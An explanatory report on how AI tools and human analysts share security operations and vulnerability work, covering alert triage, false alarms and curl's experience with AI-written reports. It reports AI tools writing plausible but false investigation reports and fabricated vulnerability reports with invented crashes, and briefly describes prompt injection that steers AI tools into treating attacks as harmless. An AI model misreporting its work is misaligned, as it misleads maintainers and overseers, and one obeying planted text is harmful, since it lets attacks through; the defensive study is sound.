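# Human judgement and AI in security operations and vulnerability analysis

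## What do machines and people each do in security work?

Vulnerability analysis means finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that an attacker can use to break its security, and getting them repaired. Security operations is the daily defence of a single organisation. A team called the security operations centre (SOC) monitors the organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) puts the typical size of such a team at two to ten people. Software has done part of both jobs for decades, and AI systems now attempt steps that used to need a person.

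### The tools

Rule-based scanners compare what they observe with patterns that people wrote in advance. Nessus, a vulnerability scanner, checks an organisation's machines for a list of known flaws. Falco monitors live activity on servers and raises an alert whenever an event matches one of its rules. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) states that rules detect known attacks quickly but have difficulty with attacks nobody has yet described, and that they need frequent updates.

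Fuzzers feed a program malformed input, often millions of variations, and record what makes it crash. Mozilla runs fuzzers against its Firefox browser. Fuzzers can find a flaw without a prior description of it, but a crash doesn't count as a vulnerability until someone shows that an attacker could use it.

Machine-learning detectors learn their criteria from past data. DeepCASE, for example, groups related sequences of security events so that an operator can review them together. Some detectors learn what is normal for a user or machine and flag departures from it, so they may detect new attacks. But Axelsson pointed out that an attacker can gradually train such a system to treat his activity as normal.

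Language-model agents carry out a task over many steps by using tools. The agent runs a search, then uses the result to choose the next search. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with older detectors, which follow a fixed procedure and cannot fetch more evidence when a case is unclear. One agent now in use is SherAgent, which traces an alert back through system logs to the attacker's point of entry. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SherAgent*, built it with a large internet company's SOC and also audited the language-model tool that the SOC had used before. The tool's own reports showed a high success rate, but the audit put it at 64.7%, mainly because the tool wrote plausible but false investigation reports.

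### From a flaw to an installed fix

A browser might have a flaw that lets an attacker take over someone's computer by sending them a malformed image. A fuzzer might hit on the flaw by chance, or an agent might find it in the source code. Mozilla has combined the two methods. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), its engineers built a harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) on top of their fuzzing set-up, and ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 on old code in the browser engine. The article credits the harness with finding and fixing 271 bugs for the Firefox 150 release.

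A finding is a claim by a tool or a person that a vulnerability exists. **Confirmation** usually means building a proof of concept, a working demonstration that someone can trigger the flaw. A machine can run the demonstration and log the crash, and agents increasingly write it too. Maintainers still have to judge whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in normal use, and whether the report repeats one they already have. AI tools have increased the number of reports awaiting that judgement. Help Net Security describes human capacity as the constraint, and adds that a dip in published vulnerabilities is often just because people were on holiday or ill.

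The next step is a **severity rating**. A confirmed vulnerability normally receives a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) copies each entry into its National Vulnerability Database, where analysts have traditionally added a severity score and a list of affected products. Defenders' software uses these data to rank what needs repair first. The analysts fell behind after a support contract lapsed in February 2024, and by the end of 2025 more than 27,000 entries were waiting. *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a government audit that found much of the scoring unnecessary, because nearly 80% of submissions already had a score from the submitter.

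NIST stopped routinely scoring vulnerabilities in April 2026. Its analysts now give priority to those that attackers already exploit, or that affect critical software or software in federal use, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). For most others, defenders depend on the score from the body that issued the CVE number, which may be the maker of the flawed product. NIST's analysts had processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). A June forecast put the number of CVEs for 2026 near 66,000, but the count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*.

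To write the **fix**, a developer works out why the image breaks the program, changes the code, and tests that the attack now fails and ordinary images still load. Language models can draft the change and automated tests can run in minutes, though in most projects a maintainer still decides whether to accept the change. **Disclosure** has to be timed, because a public description helps attackers as well as defenders. Whoever found the flaw and the maker of the software usually agree on a date, so that the fix is ready when the details come out. Software can distribute the notice, but people negotiate the date and decide how much to reveal.

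**Installation** can be fully automatic, and a home user's browser will probably update itself overnight. On a hospital's server, an administrator may have to test the update, find an hour when the machine can go offline, and accept some risk in the meantime. A scanner such as Nessus can then check that the old version is gone. In June, Help Net Security predicted that the surge in new vulnerability entries would mostly affect people who maintain code, and said they should prepare for roughly double the work. It expected the workload to stay steady for teams that patch live systems, because the share of vulnerabilities needing urgent action had not risen. That forecast assumed far fewer entries than have appeared this year.

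### From an alert to containment

A real break-in from November 2021 shows the other routine. An attacker entered a server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre at the University of Illinois, through a misconfigured database. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed the break-in from the centre's records in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. The attacker had tried several other machines the day before without success. At 03:42 the attacker found an open database port, and two minutes later downloaded three files to the server. The attacker then used the server to scan at least 250 outside machines and make 1,069 login attempts.

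**Detection** was automatic. The centre's network monitor and its rules raised an alert for each of the 1,069 attempts, along with a few dozen other alerts. Nearly all of them concerned what the server did once the attacker controlled it, rather than the break-in itself. Research on AI for SOCs has concentrated on this first step. *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 189 papers and found that 65% dealt with detection, while recovery after an attack received little attention.

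In **triage**, the next step, a junior (tier-1) analyst either closes an alert or passes it to a more experienced colleague. A wrongly closed alert may never get a second look. Simple programs already help by ranking the queue. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic might each be harmless, but all three on one machine within a day suggest an infection. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of reasoning into formulas and tests them on eight sets of alerts. On average, a randomly chosen true alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% when alerts were ranked by severity label alone. The method uses no language model or training data.

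Agents can attempt the whole triage decision. Tsegai and colleagues gave five common agent designs 1,247 alerts to investigate, and every design dismissed at least 40.4% of the alerts that belonged to attacks. The agents often treated an empty search result as a sign that the alert was harmless. Their own design, in which a second agent challenges the first agent's proposed decision and a third makes the final one, missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. That is a large improvement, but 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of web-server probing, so the result may not hold for quieter attacks.

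People also make mistakes in triage. Moosmann and colleagues showed 12 analysts real alarms from their own SOC. The analysts judged 83% correctly, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. One alarm came from the organisation's own scheduled Nessus scan, which anyone could easily dismiss by checking what that machine is for. Much of what an analyst adds in triage is local knowledge like this, and a tool can use it only if someone has written it down.

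**Investigation** means working out how the attacker got in and what else they touched. Li and colleagues found that people need 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert, while SherAgent takes under four. SherAgent has handled 53,849 alerts in production, and its builders reported a success rate above 96% in spot checks of about 2% of them. Larger incidents take far longer. At the supercomputing centre, the mostly manual work after a successful attack lasted 53 days on average.

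Language models have also taken over some of the clerical work around an investigation. A practitioner interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) said his SOC had moved automated report writing from trial into daily use. It is harder to say how common this is. Crowley (2026), writing for the SANS Institute, which sells security training, reports that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

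**Containment** limits the attack. In the 2021 case, analysts cut off traffic to and from the server, suspended related servers and blocked access to the database. Some containment at the centre is automatic. Since 2020, a router has blocked the addresses behind certain alerts in real time. Blocking an outside address by mistake usually does little harm, whereas disconnecting a server interrupts everyone who works on it. The prototype in *AgentSOC* (2026) follows this distinction. It ranks possible responses by safety and cost, and holds high-risk ones until a person approves them. A system like this has a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse its actions.

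### Why most alarms are false

A detector can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a harmless case reported as a threat, and a *false negative* is a real threat that goes unreported or that someone dismisses. In security, even a detector with low error rates usually raises more false alarms than correct ones, because attacks are so rare.

Suppose a detector screens 10,000 alerts, of which 10 are real attacks. It catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other alerts.

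| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless cases | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

The detector raises about 109 alarms and 9 of them are real, so only about 8% deserve action. Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability, gives the same answer:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

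Catching all 10 attacks would raise the share of real alarms only to about 9%, whereas wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless cases instead of 1% would raise it to about 47%. Ignoring how rare an event is is called the *base-rate fallacy*, and Axelsson worked out its consequences for intrusion detection. He imagined a small installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion touching ten records. For two-thirds of alarms to be real, even a detector that caught everything could wrongly flag only one harmless record in 100,000. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

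Real alert streams can be worse than the worked example. Yang and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts recorded at the supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022, and could tie only 0.01% to successful attacks, a tenth of the rate assumed above. At least 27% came from failed attacks. Another 49% were *benign triggers*, in which the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate reason. Practitioners disagree about whether to call these false positives. They are false positives by the definition above, since nothing harmful happened, but writing the rule more carefully would not reveal the reason, so someone has to know it.

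### Alert fatigue

Uetz and colleagues, most of whom work at the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, recently reported that six Falco rules raised 15,060 alerts in one week in a real company network, some of them from a simulated attack. That is over 2,100 a day from one of the company's several security tools. The supercomputing centre's monitor produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day for a SOC of nine. Even at the lower figure, nine people who only read alerts for eight hours would have about 11 seconds for each. The router handled some of these alerts, but the staff could not have read the rest one by one.

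Other counts are much lower. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and notes that no standard benchmark exists. Part of the gap probably comes from where alerts are counted, since filtering and removing duplicates can considerably reduce their number before an analyst sees them.

*Alert fatigue* occurs when analysts receive more alerts than they can judge properly. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) tracks it with three measures: the false-positive rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. It defines fatigue as the point at which at least one of these passes the level that the site can tolerate. Analysts cope by skimming for high severity labels or suppressing whole classes of alert.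 *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes a more lasting response, in which maintainers narrow the detection rules. Each of these responses shortens the queue but can hide an attack.

It is less clear how much of the harm comes from false alarms themselves. Axelsson expected a high proportion of false alarms to teach operators to ignore all alarms, but he had to rely on evidence from power stations and paper mills. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, compared people who faced 50% false alarms with people who faced 86%, and the second group worked more slowly and less precisely. Some loss of precision is expected, because a person with the same error rate will accept more false alarms as real when there are more of them to judge. The slower work is better evidence of a burden. However, SOC staff in one set of interviews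 that Yang and colleagues summarise complained about the volume of alerts but not about false positives, perhaps because they took most false positives to be benign triggers.

An overloaded analyst can also rely on a tool too little or too much. *Under-reliance* means rejecting a tool when it is right. In the breach of the American retailer Target, for example, the SOC did not act on alerts that fired before the attack. *Over-reliance* means following a tool when it is wrong, such as closing an alert because an agent has labelled it harmless. Much over-reliance comes from *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking it. This includes both accepting wrong advice and missing whatever the tool failed to flag. At the supercomputing centre, the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, so an analyst who relied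 on those alerts alone would have missed all four.

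## Why might human judgement still be needed?

One argument for keeping people in security decisions is that someone has to answer for a wrong action. Another is that people get some cases right that an AI tool gets wrong. There are four main reasons to think so. People know local facts that the tool lacks. Attackers change their methods, so the tool's past accuracy may not last. Attackers also write some of what the tool reads, and can mislead it. Finally, a second reader can catch the first reader's errors.

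### Local context

Suppose an administrator's account copies a customer database to an unfamiliar server at two in the morning. This could be theft, or a migration that the IT department agreed on last week. The logs look the same either way, but an analyst who heard about the migration can close the alert in seconds. The argument from context assumes that many cases depend on facts that analysts have and the tool lacks.

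Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security firm Horizon3, thinks models do lack such facts. In The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, he says AI companies train their models on public security data, which is less useful than an organisation's internal data, such as how its network is configured. He was talking about models that attack networks, but defenders use many of the same models. The article also describes a test by another firm, Ensign InfoSecurity, in which all ten models broke into a system but at least half struggled to steal login details and move between machines consistently. This fits Antani's account, since moving around a network takes more knowledge of it than getting in, though the later steps may simply be harder.

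An organisation can give the tool its context, but only what someone has recorded. A calendar of planned work, for example, would let the tool dismiss the migration. If two administrators agreed on the migration over lunch and wrote nothing down, the tool would have no record of it. Analysts can lack context too, as their often mistaken explanations in Moosmann and colleagues' study suggest.

The argument is weaker for vulnerability analysis, because a tool can read all of the source code. But whether an attacker can reach a flaw may also depend on how people install and configure the software, and maintainers often know this from experience.

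### Attackers who change their methods

A tool's accuracy figure describes past cases. For example, a tool might catch 90% of familiar attacks and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If one attack in ten is unfamiliar, it would catch 86% overall. If attackers adapt until four in ten are unfamiliar, it would catch 74%, although its old test result would still be 86%. The argument for human judgement also relies on the claim that people cope better with unfamiliar attacks, because they can work out what an attacker wants without having seen the method before.

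There is good evidence that attackers adapt. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It warns that attackers change their infrastructure quickly and write custom malware that runs only in memory, so defenders can't rely on lists of known bad addresses and files. Some intruders stayed in network devices for nearly 400 days, because these devices usually can't run standard monitoring software. *M-Trends 2026* recommends detectors that learn normal behaviour and flag departures from it, but doesn't conclude that people should make more of the decisions.

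Others think that attackers' methods have changed less than their speed. In *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike discusses four recent campaigns by attackers who used AI agents. He says the agents used exploits that defenders already knew about, but faster and in greater volume. Microsoft's researchers also found no new attack methods in the AI-assisted attacks they studied, according to Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*.

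These observations weaken the argument, but CrowdStrike spotted its four campaigns because the attackers had left their agents' files in open directories. Careless attackers are probably less inventive than those who stay hidden. Attackers can also use familiar methods in an unfamiliar order. In a campaign against Argentine healthcare organisations, an agent switched tactics 29 seconds after a defence blocked it. This doesn't show that people would cope better than a tool, since analysts also learn from past attacks.

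### Misleading input

Security tools read emails, log entries, code comments and bug reports, and attackers write some of these. A language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text and doesn't always distinguish between them. An attacker may therefore be able to plant text that leads the model to treat an attack as harmless. An analyst who saw the same text would probably find it suspicious.

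CrowdStrike (2026) reported that attackers had injected malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations to steal credentials and cryptocurrency. This is evidence that attackers can steer AI tools in real workplaces, though the company didn't say whether any of them were security tools. Horizon3 found that 21 AI models fell for decoys, such as fake login details, 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. The models were acting as attackers in that test, so they might do better or worse at judging alerts. Horizon3's Antani also promotes decoys as a defence, which gives him a reason to emphasise the result.

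But people are easy to mislead too, and 37% is not a low rate for skilled hackers. Kutscher reports that 11% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with voice phishing, in which a caller talks someone into giving away access. A human reviewer helps only if they look at the original evidence. If a planted message leads the tool to write a reassuring summary, an analyst who reads only the summary will probably make the same mistake.

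### A second reader

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) note in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that most people implicitly expect a person and an AI together to outperform either alone. This expectation assumes that the two make different mistakes and that each can correct the other's. But an analyst who sees only what the tool flags cannot correct what it missed.

Suppose some code contains 100 real vulnerabilities. The tool flags 90% of them, and the analyst recognises 80% of real vulnerabilities when she examines them. If she reviews only the tool's findings, the share that survives is:

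0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

She has rejected 18 real vulnerabilities that the tool found, and never saw the 10 that it missed. If she instead searches the code herself, and either she or the tool may report a vulnerability, they miss only what both of them miss:

1 − (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.98

Review removes false positives, a benefit these figures leave out. If the tool also produces 200 false findings and the analyst wrongly accepts 10% of them, only 20 remain after review.

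| Arrangement | Real vulnerabilities reported | False findings reported | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 90 | 200 | 31% |
| Analyst reviews the tool's findings | 72 | 20 | 78% |
| Both search, either may report | 98 | at least 200 | at most 33% |

A maintainer with little time might well prefer the 92 reports in the second row to the 290 in the first. Searching separately finds the most, but the analyst has to read all the code instead of 290 findings, and someone still has to sort the results.

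The calculation also assumes that a vulnerability the tool misses is no harder than average for the analyst. In practice, some vulnerabilities are probably hard for both. If she recognises only vulnerabilities that the tool also flags, she keeps 80 when reviewing its findings, and their separate searches find 90 in total, no more than the tool finds alone. If their mistakes overlap as little as possible, she keeps only 70 in review, but separate searches find all 100. So the less their mistakes overlap, the more vulnerabilities she adds by searching separately and the more real ones she discards in review.

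A proof of concept reduces the loss from review because the analyst can watch the attack work instead of judging from the code alone. If this raised her recognition rate to 98%, about 88 of the 90 would pass review.

The same problem arises in a SOC. With the common agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested, even a perfect analyst who reviewed only what the agents passed on would have caught at most 59.6% of the attack alerts. To catch more, she would also need to check some of the alerts the agents closed.

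The second reader can be another agent rather than a person, as in Tsegai and colleagues' design. Jamie Thomas, an IBM executive, wants AI tools to filter out duplicate and bogus vulnerability reports before they reach maintainers, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

### Attacks that move faster than approval

The most practical objection to human judgement is that it takes too long. If an attacker can finish before anyone approves a response, the approval is useless. Several security companies publish timing figures, but each measures something different.

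CrowdStrike measures *breakout time*, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. Unit 42, the incident-response team at Palo Alto Networks, measures the time from entry to data theft. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) gives its result for the fastest quarter of intrusions. Mandiant measures how long the group that breaks in takes to pass its access to a second group. Unit 42 has also timed individual commands in attacks from July to September 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals*.

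| Interval | Comparison | Recent figure | Source of the recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First machine to second, average | 1 h 58 min (2018 report) | 29 min (2025) | Criminal intrusions that CrowdStrike observed |
| Entry to data theft, fastest quarter | 285 min (previous year) | 72 min | Over 750 Unit 42 cases, October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Hand-off between groups, median | Over 8 h (2022) | 22 s (2025) | Mandiant's investigations |
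| One command to the next | 23.9 s (person) | 1.4 s (AI agent) | Unit 42, July to September 2026 |

All of these companies sell defences, and they count only the cases they see. Some of the figures have less to do with AI than they appear to. The hand-off is so short partly because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in. Mandiant has elsewhere said only that a hand-off "sometimes" takes under 30 seconds. Kutscher doesn't think AI directly caused the breaches of 2025. The fastest breakout CrowdStrike recorded took 27 seconds, but the company's chief executive, George Kurtz, has since called this "human speed with better tools".

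The reported command rates also need checking. The Jerusalem Post equates one command every 1.4 seconds with more than 800 commands in 140 minutes, but 800 commands in that time is one every 10.5 seconds. Meyers's estimate is about 1,500 an hour, or one every 2.4 seconds. A figure's meaning can also change as people repeat it. Thomas cited 29 minutes as the time it takes to exploit a vulnerability, but that figure is probably CrowdStrike's average breakout time.

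Many attackers are in no hurry. The median time that intruders went undetected in Mandiant's cases rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, and was 122 days in espionage cases. In attacks like these, an extra hour of human investigation would rarely matter.

Still, some attacks are too fast for case-by-case approval. Li and colleagues found that analysts spend 10 to 20 minutes on each high-severity alert. An analyst who started immediately could finish within CrowdStrike's 29-minute average, but not if the alert first waited half an hour in a queue. Columbus reports that in July an AI agent completed an attack on one of Amazon's decoy systems in 12 minutes and 42 seconds.

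In the September break-in at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a non-profit staffed mostly by volunteers, an AI agent used two previously unknown flaws to take full control of the institute's ticketing system within seconds. The institute detected the attack in 19 minutes but took 19 hours to mount its first response and another nine hours to contain it. The volunteers had to assemble in person, so a company with a permanent SOC would probably respond faster. DIVD still credits its staff, along with the separation between parts of its network, with stopping the attackers from going deeper. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026), the agent also interfered with its own attack and explained itself so fully in its code comments that it made the investigation easier.

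Attackers still rely on human judgement too. In another case, AI agents breached a company's network in under ten hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* estimates that human teams would normally need about two weeks for an attack on that scale. However, a person directed the agents, and a later Unit 42 study found that people still drive most such attacks.

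Speed is therefore a good reason not to wait for human approval during a fast attack, but people can still decide in advance what a tool may do, as the supercomputing centre's staff did with their automatic blocking.

It is also a weaker argument against reviewing vulnerabilities, where the delays are much longer. The median time to fully patch a vulnerability that attackers already exploit rose from 32 days to 43 in 2026, according to Verizon figures in the Russian-language article *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026). An hour of human review adds little to that. However, the US cybersecurity agency CISA now gives federal bodies three days to patch the most dangerous flaws, according to the same article, which leaves less time for review. Mandiant estimates that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability has fallen to minus seven days, which means that exploitation often begins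 before a patch exists, when faster approval can't help.

### Human error and machine search

Any case for human judgement has to consider analysts' weaknesses as well as the tool's, because people would be a poor safeguard if they were worse at the job. Moosmann and colleagues found that analysts misjudge some alarms even from their own SOC, and Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures.

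Some practitioners go further and think that models now match or surpass people at vulnerability analysis. Josh Aas takes this position in the Internet Security Research Group's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World*, written in July 2026. The group runs Let's Encrypt, which provides free security certificates for websites. Aas says that most AI-written vulnerability reports in 2025 were "slop", but that one in 2026 probably points to a real bug. He doubts that human security researchers would be more effective than models at reducing the vulnerabilities in a body of code. He advises projects to have models audit all their existing code and then review every change. He guesses that projects with enough money and motivation could remove perhaps 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026.

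This is an experienced practitioner's judgement, not a measurement. Aas's main example is Firefox, whose developers have the staff and test systems to make good use of a model's output. He expects most projects without such resources to become extremely vulnerable. Reports from outsiders can also be much worse than those from a project's own audit. According to TechRadar, Google stopped accepting submissions to its open-source reward programme on 1 October after a surge of invalid reports, many of them apparently AI-generated.

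Aas also concedes that models still often get severity or exploitability wrong. His claim is about reducing the number of vulnerabilities, and it doesn't rule out people deciding which ones matter.

### Do people and AI do better together?

If a tool is better than the analyst, adding the analyst's judgement may make the result worse. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern when they combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The researchers put the results on a common scale called Hedges' g:

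g = J × (mean score of the combination − mean score of the comparison) / pooled standard deviation

J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters mainly in small samples. A g of 0.5 means the combination did better by about half a standard deviation, and a negative g means it did worse.

On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

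In one set of experiments, people and AI working together did better than either alone on one task, but worse than the AI alone on another. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

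Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or AI alone when participants chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but not when they created something open-ended. Triage is closer to choosing from fixed options, and writing a fix is closer to open-ended creation.

These experiments are mainly of historical interest, since they predate current models and the participants included crowdworkers, students and doctors. Comparing human-AI teams with the better of people or AI alone also sets a high bar, because a SOC may not know beforehand whether its analysts or its tool will do better on next month's alerts.

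But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern when they repeated the exercise in October with 420 papers, all on generative AI. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents also did most of the work for this analysis, and the researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage.

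Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers call this finding exploratory because the experiments that divided the work this way may also have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that an analyst may contribute more by doing what the tool does badly than by judging everything it produces.

### How better tools change the arguments

Local context will become a weaker reason for needing human judgement as organisations connect their AI tools to machine inventories, staff calendars and support tickets. But each connection can make a tool easier to mislead, because outsiders write some of what those systems contain. According to Coker, Microsoft warns that an attacker who compromises an agent inherits its access to other systems. An organisation that gives a tool more context may therefore need more protection against misleading input.

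Models that reason better should also cope better with new attack methods. Someone will still need to test them on recent cases, but analysts need that testing too.

Misleading input is harder to deal with, because attackers look for the rare cases where the tool fails. If a tool resists 99.9% of attempts to mislead it, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless someone notices and intervenes.

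The value of a second reader depends on how often the tool is wrong and whether the reader makes different mistakes. A second model may not help much, since Vaccaro and colleagues caution that even models from different families can make similar errors. A person's mistakes may differ more from the tool's, but a person has less to add as the tool improves. If the tool in the earlier example flagged 98% of real vulnerabilities instead of 90%, an analyst who searched separately would raise the share found by 1.6 percentage points instead of 8. If she only reviewed the tool's findings, she would discard about 20 real vulnerabilities instead of 18.

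## What do people find when they check vulnerabilities reported by AI?

Human review adds most when the AI is often wrong. Several open-source projects and AI companies have counted how many AI-assisted findings were confirmed by human reviewers, and the share ranges from under 5% to 94%. Much of this difference arises because some reviewers checked whether a finding described a real bug, while others checked whether it described a vulnerability, which is a stricter test because many real bugs are of no use to an attacker.

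### How curl's reports changed

curl is a program and code library that transfers data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that the library runs in thirty billion installations. Until early 2026 the project had a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for vulnerabilities they reported through a platform called HackerOne.

In 2025 many of these reports were fabricated. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one of them. The function named in the report did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugging session that supposedly recorded the crash was made up. Two reports from a single week included demonstration code that didn't use curl, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] September 19, 2025*. He also received several accurate and detailed reports that week, though most of the real problems were fairly harmless. Shortly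 before Christmas he counted twelve HackerOne submissions in a week, several of them fabricated and none of them a confirmed vulnerability (*[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*).

The software company Pinggy quotes Stenberg as saying that fewer than one in twenty reports across 2025 were real. It also says he estimated that, by July, about 20% of reports were fabricated. Both figures are second-hand, but they fit his weekly notes.

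The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 and left HackerOne. It tried taking reports through GitHub, which hosts its code, and returned to HackerOne in March. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, says that by then reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, and that nearly all showed signs of AI but most were now very good. The maintainers confirmed 15% to 16% as vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. A larger share than before described real bugs that weren't vulnerabilities.

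Better models are a more likely cause than the end of the bounty, though that may have put off people who only wanted the money. The end of the bounty can't be the whole explanation, because developers from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend.

Maintainers still found some decisions hard after the reports improved. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, one Friday in April they confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then changed their minds and called it "just a bug". If the people who know the code best can reverse themselves like this, some of the disagreement between AI tools and reviewers is about what counts as a vulnerability rather than about the facts.

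The most detailed recent check concerns OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On 5 November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, rating one medium and the other 44 low. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five (11%) as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 (80%) as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all. The remaining finding objected to correct code, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

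Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) described a real problem, but only 11% described a vulnerability. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but applied the label "vulnerability" far too readily. The maintainers had also become stricter, and now reject more of the far-fetched cases that they might once have rated low severity. A year earlier, they might have accepted more than 11% of the same findings as vulnerabilities.

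The 11% is below curl's average for 2026. Another 43% or so of the year's earlier reports described ordinary bugs, so more than half pointed to something real. Stenberg says fabricated reports have practically disappeared since spring, but in August he banned a reporter whose AI had "grossly misled" him, according to *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*. Detailed duplicates have become common, though Stenberg gives no rate.

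By late November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Stenberg had predicted close to 50 in April.

### Other projects with open inboxes

OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the world's web traffic, received a little over 400 reports in 12 months and published 43 vulnerabilities. That is about one for every ten reports, close to curl's rate. The comparison is only approximate, because not every reporter used AI and OpenSSL may publish a vulnerability months after receiving the report.

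Some AI-assisted reporters do much better than a project's average. A single OpenSSL release fixed 12 security flaws, all reported by AISLE, a company that searches code with its own AI system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* quotes Tomáš Mráz, chief technical officer of the OpenSSL Foundation, praising the quality of the reports. AISLE has also found at least 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or individual. Stenberg credits both the tool and the skilled people behind it. Neither project has said how many of AISLE's reports it turned down, so a confirmation rate can't be calculated from these figures.

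Duplicate reports have been a particular burden for the Linux kernel project, because people run similar tools on the same code and find the same flaws. Each report may be accurate, but someone still has to notice that two long, differently worded reports have the same cause. Duplicates do provide some information, since a flaw that two researchers found with ordinary tools is one an attacker could probably find too.

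Other organisations have changed their rules for reporters. GitHub requires reports to include a proof of concept. In March, Google began to demand stronger proof for bug reports to its open-source reward programme, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Some reports had contained invented accounts of how to trigger a vulnerability, and others had described bugs with little effect on security. The new rule evidently didn't stop the invalid reports, and Google suspended the programme in October.

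Google's own tools can now explain a bug and suggest a fix, so the company no longer values long write-ups. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes it as preferring short reports that contain only a demonstration and the files needed to check it.

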